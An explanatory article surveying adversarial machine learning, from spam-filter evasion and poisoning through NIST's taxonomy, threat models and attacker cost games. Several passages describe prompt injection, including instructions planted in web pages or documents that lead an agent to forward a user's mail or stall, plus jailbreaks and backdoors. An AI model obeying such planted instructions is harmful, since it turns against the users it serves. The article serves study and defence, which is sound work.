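# Adversarial machine learning: how AI models are deliberately deceived and manipulated

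## What adversarial machine learning studies and where it began

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. An attacker, or adversary, might reword an email so that a spam filter lets it through, or add false examples to a model's training data. Other attackers question a model until its answers reveal private records, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. These attacks don't require a break-in in the usual sense, because a learning system gets its behavior from examples, and an attacker can tamper with those examples or exploit situations they don't cover. The field began with spam filters and network security in the early 2000s, and much of it now concerns language models.

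### Classifiers and the assumption behind them

The simplest target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter labels each email as spam or legitimate, and an intrusion detector labels network traffic as normal or intrusion. Experts used to write the rules for such detectors by hand. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that researchers turned to learning because handwritten rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, while a learning system can pick up differences that no expert thought to list.

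In supervised learning the developer collects a training set, which consists of inputs together with their correct labels. A training algorithm then searches a family of possible functions for the one that fits those labels best. Write x₁ to xₙ for the inputs, y₁ to yₙ for the correct labels, and ℓ for a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. The algorithm looks for the function f that makes this sum as small as possible:

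ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

This is the training stage, and it produces a function called the model. At the deployment stage, the developer uses the model on new inputs that have no labels.

The sum covers only old inputs, but the developer cares about new ones. Developers usually assume that future inputs will follow the same probability distribution as the training set, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. If next month's mail resembles last month's, a filter that did well on last month's mail should also do well on next month's, provided it has not merely memorized its examples. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training, but these come from the same source as the training examples, so the test relies on the same assumption.

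*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data mining algorithms assume that data arise independently of what the data miner does, and that this is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. Methods already existed for data that change over time, a problem known as concept drift, but they were no help here because they did not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Retraining a spam filter can keep up with seasonal changes in the vocabulary of ordinary mail, which happen whether or not anyone runs a filter. But spammers change their vocabulary in response to the filter, so they will change it again after the filter is retrained.

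The filter in their experiment, a naive Bayes classifier, essentially gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Words more common in legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer who knows the weights can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add enough of these words to bring the total below the threshold.

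Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The filter was unchanged and remained as accurate as before on unaltered mail, but that accuracy no longer indicated how well it would catch the spammer's messages. A second filter, which predicted how this spammer would disguise each message, missed only 93 under the word-adding attack. This result is encouraging, but it relies on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer follows the predicted strategy.

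Training keeps a model's total loss low over typical inputs, so the model can be badly wrong on rare kinds of input without raising that loss much. These errors hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause them and then send only those.

Attackers can also interfere with training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) note that security systems of this kind typically retrain on new data at intervals. Anyone who can send such a system mail or traffic may therefore influence what it later learns. Barreno and colleagues had earlier identified the same problem in systems that learn continuously. Continuous learning relaxes the stationarity assumption, since the model can follow slow changes in the data, but it also lets an attacker try to steer those changes, and gradual manipulation may be hard to notice.

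### Language models and agents

Unlike a classifier, which produces a label, a language model produces text. It is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody has to label this text because it already contains the next token. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of good answers and on human judgments about which of two answers is better. They do this partly to make the model useful and partly to curb harmful output. In deployment, the model writes its reply one token at a time.

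*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how input usually reaches the model. A company that builds, say, a financial assistant writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions about how the assistant should behave. The user's question comes after it, and any documents the application looks up are added too. All of this arrives as one stream of text, with no separate channels for instructions and the material they apply to. Developers can mark where each part starts, but the marks belong to the same stream, and only training leads the model to treat the parts differently. This matters a great deal for security because a sentence in a retrieved document that reads like a command may have the effect of one.

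Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or an address. The equivalent attack on language models is called prompt injection.

An agent is a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again. Each pass can bring in text from a source that neither the user nor the developer controls. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a spam filter's. A spam filter's mistake puts a message in the wrong folder, but an agent with access to a mailbox and a command line might forward the message to a stranger or delete the archive.

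### What counts as an attack on machine learning

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. They also include the design of systems that can withstand such attacks, a property they call robustness. Fourteen years earlier, Huang and colleagues had put defense first, describing the field as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". The two definitions cover much the same work, but NIST's is narrower, because almost any hostile act against a learning system might seem to qualify under the older one.

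An ordinary error in a model becomes the means of an attack when someone exploits it. A spam filter may send a genuine invoice to the junk folder because the invoice happens to share words with past spam. Nobody arranged that error, and Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws such as plain inaccuracy out of scope when they cause failures without an adversary. But if a spammer notices that the filter accepts anything that looks like a conference announcement, and starts to write that way, the spammer is exploiting the filter's error. Barreno and colleagues already counted this as a type of attack, in which the adversary leaves the training process alone and searches for intrusions that the detector happens to permit.

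The definition sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit, regardless of the size of the loss. If a thief obtains a server password and copies the file that holds a model, the attack falls outside the field, because it would have worked just as well on a payroll spreadsheet. Vassilev and colleagues assign attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. Model extraction does belong to the field. Without breaking into the server, the attacker sends the model a long series of inputs and reconstructs its parameters or behavior from the outputs, which carry information about the function the model has learned. The two attacks could do nearly the same damage.

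Adversarial machine learning also excludes attacks that use AI only as a tool against other targets. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, includes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial generative AI services to mount a widespread campaign. The targets were ordinary devices with weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker reportedly got into them with credentials stolen in earlier incidents.

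The central case is an input that an attacker has doctored to make a model give the wrong answer, which researchers call an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs, and people whose glasses caused a recognition system to misidentify them. In such cases the software runs as written, with no leaked password or crash, but the function it has learned gives the wrong answer for that input.

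A single incident can involve both conventional security and adversarial machine learning. A thief might use a stolen password to alter the training data. The break-in is a conventional security problem, but corrupting the model this way, known as poisoning, belongs to adversarial machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the AI supply chain. A model built from other people's data, code and pretrained components inherits the usual risks of third-party software, and only attacks that rely on the statistical properties of learning count as adversarial machine learning. They also observe that defenders do best to consider the whole system, including software, networks and storage. The distinction is useful for organizing knowledge about attacks, but it leaves out too much to serve as a plan for protecting a company.

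Prompt injection fits the definition less clearly. NIST's taxonomy includes it, but Vassilev and colleagues blame it on a shared channel for instructions and data, a flaw also found in databases, which are not statistical systems. One can argue that prompt injection still fits because a language model decides what to treat as an instruction using patterns learned from data, and the attacker exploits those patterns. That argument is reasonable, but it involves an extra step that isn't necessary in the stop sign example.

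### From spam filters to language models

Adversarial machine learning began before researchers discovered that neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, were easy to fool. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call the common belief that the field started with that discovery the primary misconception about the subject. They had worked in the older tradition and so had some stake in who came first, but the dates support them.

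The first work on adversarial machine learning is traced to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their study of spam filtering. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites another work from that year, by John Graham-Cumming, as an early example of getting spam past a filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon dropped the least realistic assumption of the first studies, that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. It examined how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and gave efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as a naive Bayes filter does. If physical trickery counts, the history goes back further, to experiments in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

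Meanwhile, spammers were trying to evade filters on real mail. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then added random noise to the images, which made them look much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out spam bots.

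In March 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley published "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" They used an intrusion detector as their running example and asked whether an attacker could send it events that would make it malfunction, either by letting a particular intrusion through or by raising so many false alarms that administrators would switch it off. They sorted attacks by the attacker's influence over training, how specific the target was, and the kind of harm. They did not give a yes-or-no answer to the question in their title, but they proposed several defenses and described that part of the work as speculative.

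A research community formed soon afterwards. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted computer-worm signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. A major machine learning conference held a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007. In 2011, Huang and colleagues described an "emerging field" and used its present name in their paper's title.

The neural network results came later. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, and separately Christian Szegedy and colleagues, published attacks on learned classifiers. Szegedy's group showed that image-recognition networks give wrong answers when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to see. (Biggio and Roli date the second paper to 2014, which is the source of the mistaken starting date.) This finding was startling, unlike the spam work, because the altered pictures looked unchanged and the networks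 that failed were then transforming computer vision. Spam padded with innocent words looks padded, and the filters it beat were simple. Interest rose steeply, and Biggio and Roli complain that many of the newcomers rediscovered phenomena that the older literature had already explored.

Since then the field has turned to language models, and Rando and colleagues argue that this has made its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The image problem was clearly defined, because an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to cause a wrong label, and researchers could measure success by counting the wrong labels. A language model has no single task. Attackers may want it to produce something "harmful", a word with no formal definition, and they may type anything to get it. The distinction between training data and future data has also blurred, because the training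 text spans nearly the whole internet and may already contain whatever a researcher wants to use as a test. Rando and colleagues add that the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of effort, which is a fair reason for caution about language models.

NIST's attempts to establish a common vocabulary follow the same path. Its first draft was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The 2025 report treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models. According to the report, predictive systems still made up most industrial applications, and the literature had grown quickly, with more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition about what it calls "super intelligence" systems (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates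 on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them. NIST is taking comments on it until December 18.

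## What attackers want

An attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack, whom it harms and which defenses are worth using. Barreno and colleagues designed their 2006 classification around an intrusion detector. NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers more goals, partly because attackers now have more to steal from models and more capabilities to misuse.

### Three axes for describing an attack

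Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on three axes, which they call influence, specificity and security violation. They use "intrusion" for an act against the computers that their detector protects, such as breaking into a server, and "attack" for an act against the detector itself, such as training it to overlook the break-in.

Influence concerns whether the attacker affects training. A causative attack changes what the detector learns by influencing its training data. For example, an attacker might send traffic that slowly teaches the detector to treat a known break-in technique as normal. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished detector, or analyzes it offline, to find out what it already lets through.

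Attacks range in specificity from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker cares about one network event or a small set of them, such as a particular break-in technique that works on a particular server. An indiscriminate attacker will accept any intrusion that gets past the detector. A targeted attack depends on where a single event falls relative to the decision boundary, the line between what the detector calls normal and what it calls an intrusion. Barreno and colleagues therefore suggest placing the boundary partly at random, which makes it harder to push the boundary past that event. Randomness helps less against an indiscriminate attacker, who can use any gap, and it also raises the detector's ordinary error rate.

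Security violation separates two kinds of damage. An integrity attack makes the detector classify intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the detector becomes effectively unusable. Combining the three axes gives the following goals:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the detector to permit one chosen intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service |
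| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the detector to permit at least one intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the whole detector unusable |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find a permitted intrusion within a small set | Find a set of events that the detector misclassifies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any permitted intrusion | No separate goal |

The exploratory attack on availability is the least convincing entry, because finding events that the detector gets wrong does not disable it. The attacker would still have to send many such events.

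The axes also leave out theft. Barreno and colleagues mention that an attack may make a learner reveal information about its internal state, but their third axis offers only integrity and availability, so a leak counts only as a step toward an intrusion. That simplification was reasonable for an intrusion detector, whose secrets are useful mainly to people who want to get past it. It works less well for a model that was trained on medical records or was expensive to build, because an attacker may want what the model contains for its own sake.

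### The four goals in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems by three goals and add a fourth for generative models.

An availability breakdown disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to a system's outputs or functions. It harms both those users and the system's owner. The attack may take place during training, but people usually feel its effects only after deployment.

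In an integrity violation, an attacker makes a system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that serve the attacker's goals. The victim is usually whoever relies on the output, such as the recipient of a disguised spam message that gets past a filter, or a user who trusts a chatbot that an attacker has made summarize a source falsely or recommend a fraudulent product.

A privacy compromise is unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information in an AI system. Such information includes the training data, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and architecture, and sensitive material the model reads while in use, such as a company's internal documents. The victims may be people whose records were used in training, users whose mail the system can read, or the company that owns the model.

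Misuse enablement means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Many of these restrictions are meant to stop the system from producing output that could harm others, so the likely victims are outsiders, such as the target of a piece of malware. The attacker is often the user and gets the output they requested.

An attacker's goal does not determine the method. The index in Vassilev and colleagues' report lists prompt injection under all four goals, and who is harmed depends on who injects the prompt. When the attacker is the system's main user, the harm usually falls on the owner or on outsiders. When a third party plants instructions in a web page that the model reads, the main user is often the one harmed. The index's fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes how an attack arrives rather than its goal.

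NIST redefined the fourth goal in 2025. The previous edition, NIST (2024), called it abuse and defined it as repurposing a generative system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives, such as promoting hate speech or producing malicious code. Applying that definition required judging whether a purpose was abusive, whereas the 2025 definition requires only that someone got around a restriction. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the techniques for doing so are often the same whatever the restriction is meant to prevent, so a taxonomy can describe them without listing every kind of misuse. This is a sensible way to organize techniques, but it makes the category depend on each developer's rules, so a request that counts as an attack on one model may be ordinary use of another.

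Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals in their March 2025 report, which is still NIST's latest final edition. They do the same in the draft of the next edition, but the wording may still change.

### Cases that strain the categories

Some inputs only make a model slow and expensive to run, and its answers may still be correct. Vassilev and colleagues call the use of such inputs an energy-latency attack. Models run quickly partly because hardware and software take shortcuts, such as skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can look for inputs on which these shortcuts save little, so that the model takes longer to respond, uses much more energy and heats up the hardware. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model, and researchers have developed such attacks for many tasks in image recognition and language processing.

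Barreno and colleagues' axes don't cover this case, because they define an availability attack by the classification errors it causes. NIST counts it as an availability breakdown, and the word "timely" in the definition justifies this when customers share machines, since one person's inputs can delay everyone else's if they need a lot of computation. But if the owner rents extra computing power to keep up, other users notice nothing and the whole loss is a larger bill. Strictly, the definition doesn't cover that outcome, although the owner would certainly regard it as an attack.

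An attacker can also slow down a language model by planting a short instruction in a document the model will read. The instruction is to carry out a time-consuming task before answering, which keeps the user who asked the question waiting. The attacker needs control over a document but not direct access to the model. Researchers have demonstrated this as a proof of concept, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

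Because normal events vastly outnumber intrusions, even a modest rise in the false alarm rate can make an administrator switch off Barreno and colleagues' detector. On a network with a million normal events a day, a rate of 0.01% produces 100 false alarms, which a small team could check, but a rate of 1% produces 10,000.

An attack that gets an intrusion detector switched off is an availability attack, but it lets every intrusion through, which is more than most integrity attacks achieve. The category describes the damage to the detector, not the attacker's motive. An administrator who treats the episode as an ordinary outage may miss the intrusion that follows.

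An attack is harder to classify when its errors affect only one victim. An attacker might poison a spam filter so that it rejects all mail from a rival company. Barreno and colleagues class this as a targeted availability attack, because the system has become unusable for one person or service. Under NIST's definitions, it seems to be an integrity violation, because the filter works for everyone else and makes exactly the mistakes the attacker chose.

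NIST classifies model theft as a privacy compromise, although an attacker can reconstruct a commercial model from its outputs, and so take something valuable from the company that built it, without leaking anyone's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional cybersecurity would use the word "confidentiality", but researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for both secrets about a model and the records it learned from. Within that category, they still distinguish model privacy attacks from data privacy attacks.

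Differential privacy is a technique that limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one training record. It protects the training data rather than the model, so it offers no guarantee against model theft. A company that took "privacy" in its everyday sense could mistakenly pay for differential privacy to keep its model from being stolen.

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them so that a developer who trains on them without permission gets a worse model. These artists are harder to think of as attackers, but under NIST's definitions this is poisoning. It would be an integrity violation if the artist wants the model to learn something specific and wrong, and an availability breakdown if the artist wants the model to become generally useless. If the model merely learns nothing from the altered picture, it is no worse than it would have been without it, and it is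 difficult to identify any violation.

Under all of these definitions, "attacker" describes a person's role in relation to a system, regardless of who owned the pictures, whether the artist agreed to their use, or who is in the right. NIST's 2024 edition includes a similar technique among its defenses, "immunizing" images so that image generators cannot easily edit them for malicious purposes, though it adds that this needs a supporting policy to be practical. There too, someone prepares a picture so that another person's model will fail on it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested a similar reversal, in which a learning system might feed its adversary misleading data and so put the adversary in much the same position as a learner under a causative attack.

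A novelist who talks a chatbot into writing a kind of violent scene that its developer has blocked harms no other user, and arguably harms nobody. This is still misuse enablement, because NIST's definition requires only that the novelist deliberately get around a technical restriction. Harm to others appears in the definition as an example of what restrictions are meant to prevent. A user who simply asks for something that the terms of service forbid, and gets it, has not circumvented a technical restriction, however harmful the result.

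The novelist's success could also count as an integrity violation, since the chatbot served the user's objectives instead of its intended ones. The best reason for a separate category is that integrity violations usually deceive or fail someone who depends on the system, whereas the novelist knows what the chatbot did and wanted it to do so.

### Why free text makes success harder to define

For a classifier, the count of wrong labels gives an exact attack success rate. Write xᵢ′ for the attacker's altered version of input xᵢ, and let yᵢ and f stand for the correct label and the model, as before. Over n test inputs, the rate is:

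(number of inputs for which f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ n

Two laboratories that test the same model on the same altered inputs should get the same figure. The only judgment is in choosing the correct labels, which happens before the attack begins.

A language model's reply usually has no correct label to compare it with. If the attacker wants "harmful" output, a person or a program has to read each reply and decide whether it qualifies, so the success rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. According to Rando and colleagues, early studies of jailbreaks judged replies crudely, by searching them for particular phrases. Researchers have largely replaced this method with a second language model as the judge.

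Many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. Suppose researchers send a model 100 forbidden requests. The model refuses 40, gives vague or useless answers to 35, and gives real help with 25. A judge that counts every reply other than a refusal reports a success rate of 60%, while one that counts only real help reports 25%.

Rando and colleagues note that human judges without expertise struggle to tell whether, for instance, instructions for building a bomb would work. A language model used as a judge may itself be open to attack.

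Scores can also mislead when a defense resembles the judge that grades it. Suppose the judge recognizes 20 of the 25 harmful replies in the example, and the developer installs an output filter that works the same way. The filter blocks those 20 replies, so the measured attack success rate falls to zero, although five harmful replies still get through. Rando and colleagues warn that this kind of correlation can produce near-perfect scores for defenses that fail wherever the judge fails.

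Even a perfect judge of harmful text could not fully determine whether an attack or a defense works. If a user types in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but few people would call this a meaningful attack because the user has gained nothing. A model that refuses every request never produces harmful text but is useless, so a fair test of a defense also has to measure how helpful the model remains. Researchers can check a classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary inputs, but people disagree about what makes a language model's answer useful.

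Rando and colleagues count defining success as a difficulty in all six research areas they examine, including prompt injection, but this difficulty does not seem to apply to some attacks on agents. If an attacker wants an agent to forward a user's mail to a particular address, researchers can check the record of sent messages to see whether it did, without having to decide whether the text was harmful. Some cases are borderline, such as an agent that drafts the message and then asks the user whether to send it, but researchers can decide how to count those before the test begins.

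## What attackers know, control and can afford

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. For example, two people may want to get spam past the same filter, but one is a former employee with a copy of the filter and the other is an outsider who can only see which messages arrive. A defense that stops the outsider may do nothing against the former employee, so calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker.

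### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chose before training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

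Some gray-box attackers know the feature representation, the list of measurements that a system computes from a raw input and passes to the model. A malware detector might reduce each program to a list of the system functions it calls. An attacker who doesn't know this could rewrite much of a program without changing its score. Vassilev and colleagues note that this knowledge is important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where systems often extract features first.

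Researchers use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions from published papers. In one paper the white-box attacker has the training data, but in another it explicitly does not. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has almost everything except the training data. A fourth uses "black-box" for an attacker who already has models trained for the same task as the target. Two defenses that passed "white-box" tests may therefore have faced quite different attackers, so readers need to check what each attacker had.

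### What the attacker controls

An attacker's knowledge is what they can find out, and their capabilities are what they can change or send. The table combines the capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list for predictive and generative systems.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or alter some of the training examples | Poisoning |
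| Label control | Choose the labels on those examples too | Poisoning with spam labeled as legitimate |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Planting a backdoor |
| Source code control | Change the training code or a library it uses | Planting a backdoor |
| Test data control | Alter the inputs that a deployed model receives | Evasion |
| Query access | Send inputs and see outputs | Model extraction |
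| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that a model reads while in use | Indirect prompt injection |

NIST's entry for labels is "label limit", meaning that the attacker doesn't control them. This is common. Anyone can post a picture online, but a worker hired by the developer may label it. An attacker may also need several capabilities. To use a backdoor planted through poisoned data, they must first alter the training examples and later put the trigger into an input.

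Query access varies by system. Some systems return only a label, while others add a confidence score. If a change to a message moves its spam score from 0.91 to 0.88, the spammer learns that the change helped, which they couldn't tell from a label that stayed at "spam". Similarly, some language model services also return token probabilities or let the user adjust how random the output is.

An attacker may know a lot about a model but have little control over it, or the reverse. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can study them and alter their own copy. This is enough for someone who wants to remove the model's refusals for private use, but an attacker who wants to harm a hospital that runs the model must persuade it to install the altered version. Conversely, a customer of a fine-tuning service may be able to change a model's parameters without seeing them.

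### Why researchers test against a well-informed attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it, as long as the key stays secret. Descriptions leak, and an army can replace a key far more easily than a whole cipher. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) cites this principle as the reason researchers have mainly studied attacks and defenses in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows both the model and the defense.

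The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because Kerckhoffs allowed the defender one secret, the key, and a typical classifier has no equivalent. White-box tests are in this respect harsher than Kerckhoffs's principle, since the defender may have nothing left to hide if the attacker knows all the parameters.

There is also a practical argument for them. A well-informed attacker can do anything that a less informed one can, simply by ignoring the extra information. If S stands for the success rate of the best possible attack at each level of knowledge, with everything else equal, then:

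S(white-box) ≥ S(gray-box) ≥ S(black-box)

A defense that survives the best white-box attack should therefore survive the others. But researchers can't be sure they have found the best attack, and they sometimes report that a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "hardness inversion". The likely explanation is that the white-box attack was poor, for instance because its search got stuck.

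Defenders also cannot predict what attackers will learn. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and describes attacks that got around seven of nine defenses accepted at one conference. Such attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defense, are called adaptive.

Ahmed and colleagues object that white-box tests assume knowledge that only an insider could have, while companies worry mainly about outsiders. This objection is fair for a fraud detector that never leaves a bank's servers, but much weaker for a model whose developer has published the parameters, because every outsider then has most of what an insider has.

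### When an attack is worth its cost

Even an attacker who knows everything may decide that an attack is not worth it. Dalvi and colleagues accounted for this in their 2004 study of spam filtering, which modeled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier's owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones. The adversary gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change to a message. That loss can be money or a weaker sales pitch, so a spammer will not disguise a message so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

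Let W(x, x′) be the total cost of turning a message x into an altered version x′, and let V be what the spammer gains if the message gets through instead of being caught. The gap is the distance between the message's spam score and the filter's threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage, and then follows a simple rule:

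- If W(x, x′) < V for the cheapest successful x′, send x′.
- Otherwise, send x unchanged.

Suppose a message scores 2.0 above the threshold and success is worth 2.5 to the spammer. The spammer can choose from three changes. Change A lowers the score by 1.2 at a cost of 1, B by 0.9 at a cost of 1, and C by 2.1 at a cost of 3.

| Changes made | Score falls by | Cost | Result if the gap is 2.0 | Result if the gap is 2.2 |
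|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 | Caught | Caught |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | Caught | Caught |
| A and B | 2.1 | 2 | Gets through | Caught |
| C | 2.1 | 3 | Gets through | Caught |
| B and C | 3.0 | 4 | Gets through | Gets through |
| A and C | 3.3 | 4 | Gets through | Gets through |
| A, B and C | 4.2 | 5 | Gets through | Gets through |

With a gap of 2.0, the spammer pays 2 for changes A and B and makes a net gain of 0.5. Change C would also fool the filter, but the spammer would lose 0.5.

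Now suppose the filter's owner lowers the threshold by 0.2, which makes the filter stricter and widens the gap to 2.2. A and B together fall just short, and so does C. The spammer could still fool the filter, but the cheapest way now costs 4, more than the 2.5 that success would bring, so the spammer gives up. A spammer who valued success at 5 would carry on. The stricter filter also blocks any honest message that scored less than 0.2 below the old threshold, so the owner has to weigh that lost mail against the spam it stops.

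Dalvi and colleagues used a shortcut to rule out messages that the spammer could not get past the filter. In the example, change A lowers the score the most per unit of cost, by 1.2. A spammer who must keep the total cost below 2.5 can therefore lower a score by less than 3.0 (1.2 × 2.5), so no combination of changes will work for a message with a gap of 3.0 or more.

The experiments set the value of success at 20 and the cost of each word at 1, which under this rule gave a limit of 20 words. Another version set the cost at 0.1 per added character, which allowed 200 characters, and the ordinary filter missed 477 of the 481 spam messages.

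They also let the two sides play repeatedly. When the spammer could only add words, the game never stabilized, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer first added words typical of honest mail. Those words then appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of honest mail, and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as signs of honest mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

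Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither side was likely to know as much about the other as the game assumes, but they thought each could usually make a rough guess.

### Learning about a filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek objected in 2005 that real attackers rarely know the classifier and have to learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. They concentrated on experiment. A spammer, for example, can open an account protected by the filter, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek studied how many messages it would take to find a good disguise for the spam.

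The attacker in their model starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can query the filter with any others. The attacker also has a cost function, as in the game above, and tries to find a message that gets through at or near the lowest possible cost, with a practical number of queries. This is easier than reconstructing the whole filter, because a spammer only needs to understand the part that blocks a particular message.

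Lowd and Meek proved that this is feasible for linear classifiers such as the naive Bayes filter. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. Lowd and Meek also proved that working out whether a given feature ever affects the filter's decision can be computationally intractable, so an attacker can evade a filter without being able to work it out fully.

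To test this on real mail, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy model, which learns its weights differently. The training data was 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled by hand, and both filters used almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker did not know these features and worked from one of three lists of English words: a 23,000-word dictionary, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 words chosen at random from those the filter used. Lowd and Meek measured the attacker's effort as the number of words added or disguised. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

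| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

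More than half of these runs ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and even the worst was only 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a feature that affected the decision and so could not begin. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get past this by starting from a different pair of messages.

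The attacker needed far less knowledge than Dalvi and colleagues had assumed, but had to send many queries to make up for it. A mail provider might well notice 261,000 test messages sent to one account, and could retrain its filter before the spammer finished. Even 9,000 is a lot of mail. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyze, and said that someone who knew about spam could use far fewer queries.

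Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* that someone searching for an adversarial example usually throws away the answers to failed queries. Those answers are valuable to someone who wants to copy the model, so the two attackers could share the cost of the queries or trade the data. A threat model that gives each attacker a separate budget would miss such cooperation.

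### The dispute over realism

Since 2018, some researchers have argued that much of the field's research is about attackers who don't exist. Gilmer and colleagues began with what attackers of real products are free to do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a recording of a television screen. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it contains the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a false face can show the camera anything.

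Well over fifty papers on defenses assumed a much more limited attacker, who receives an input chosen at random and may make only small changes to it, often too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling example. A less visible attack might last longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker can always make a visible change if an invisible one fails.

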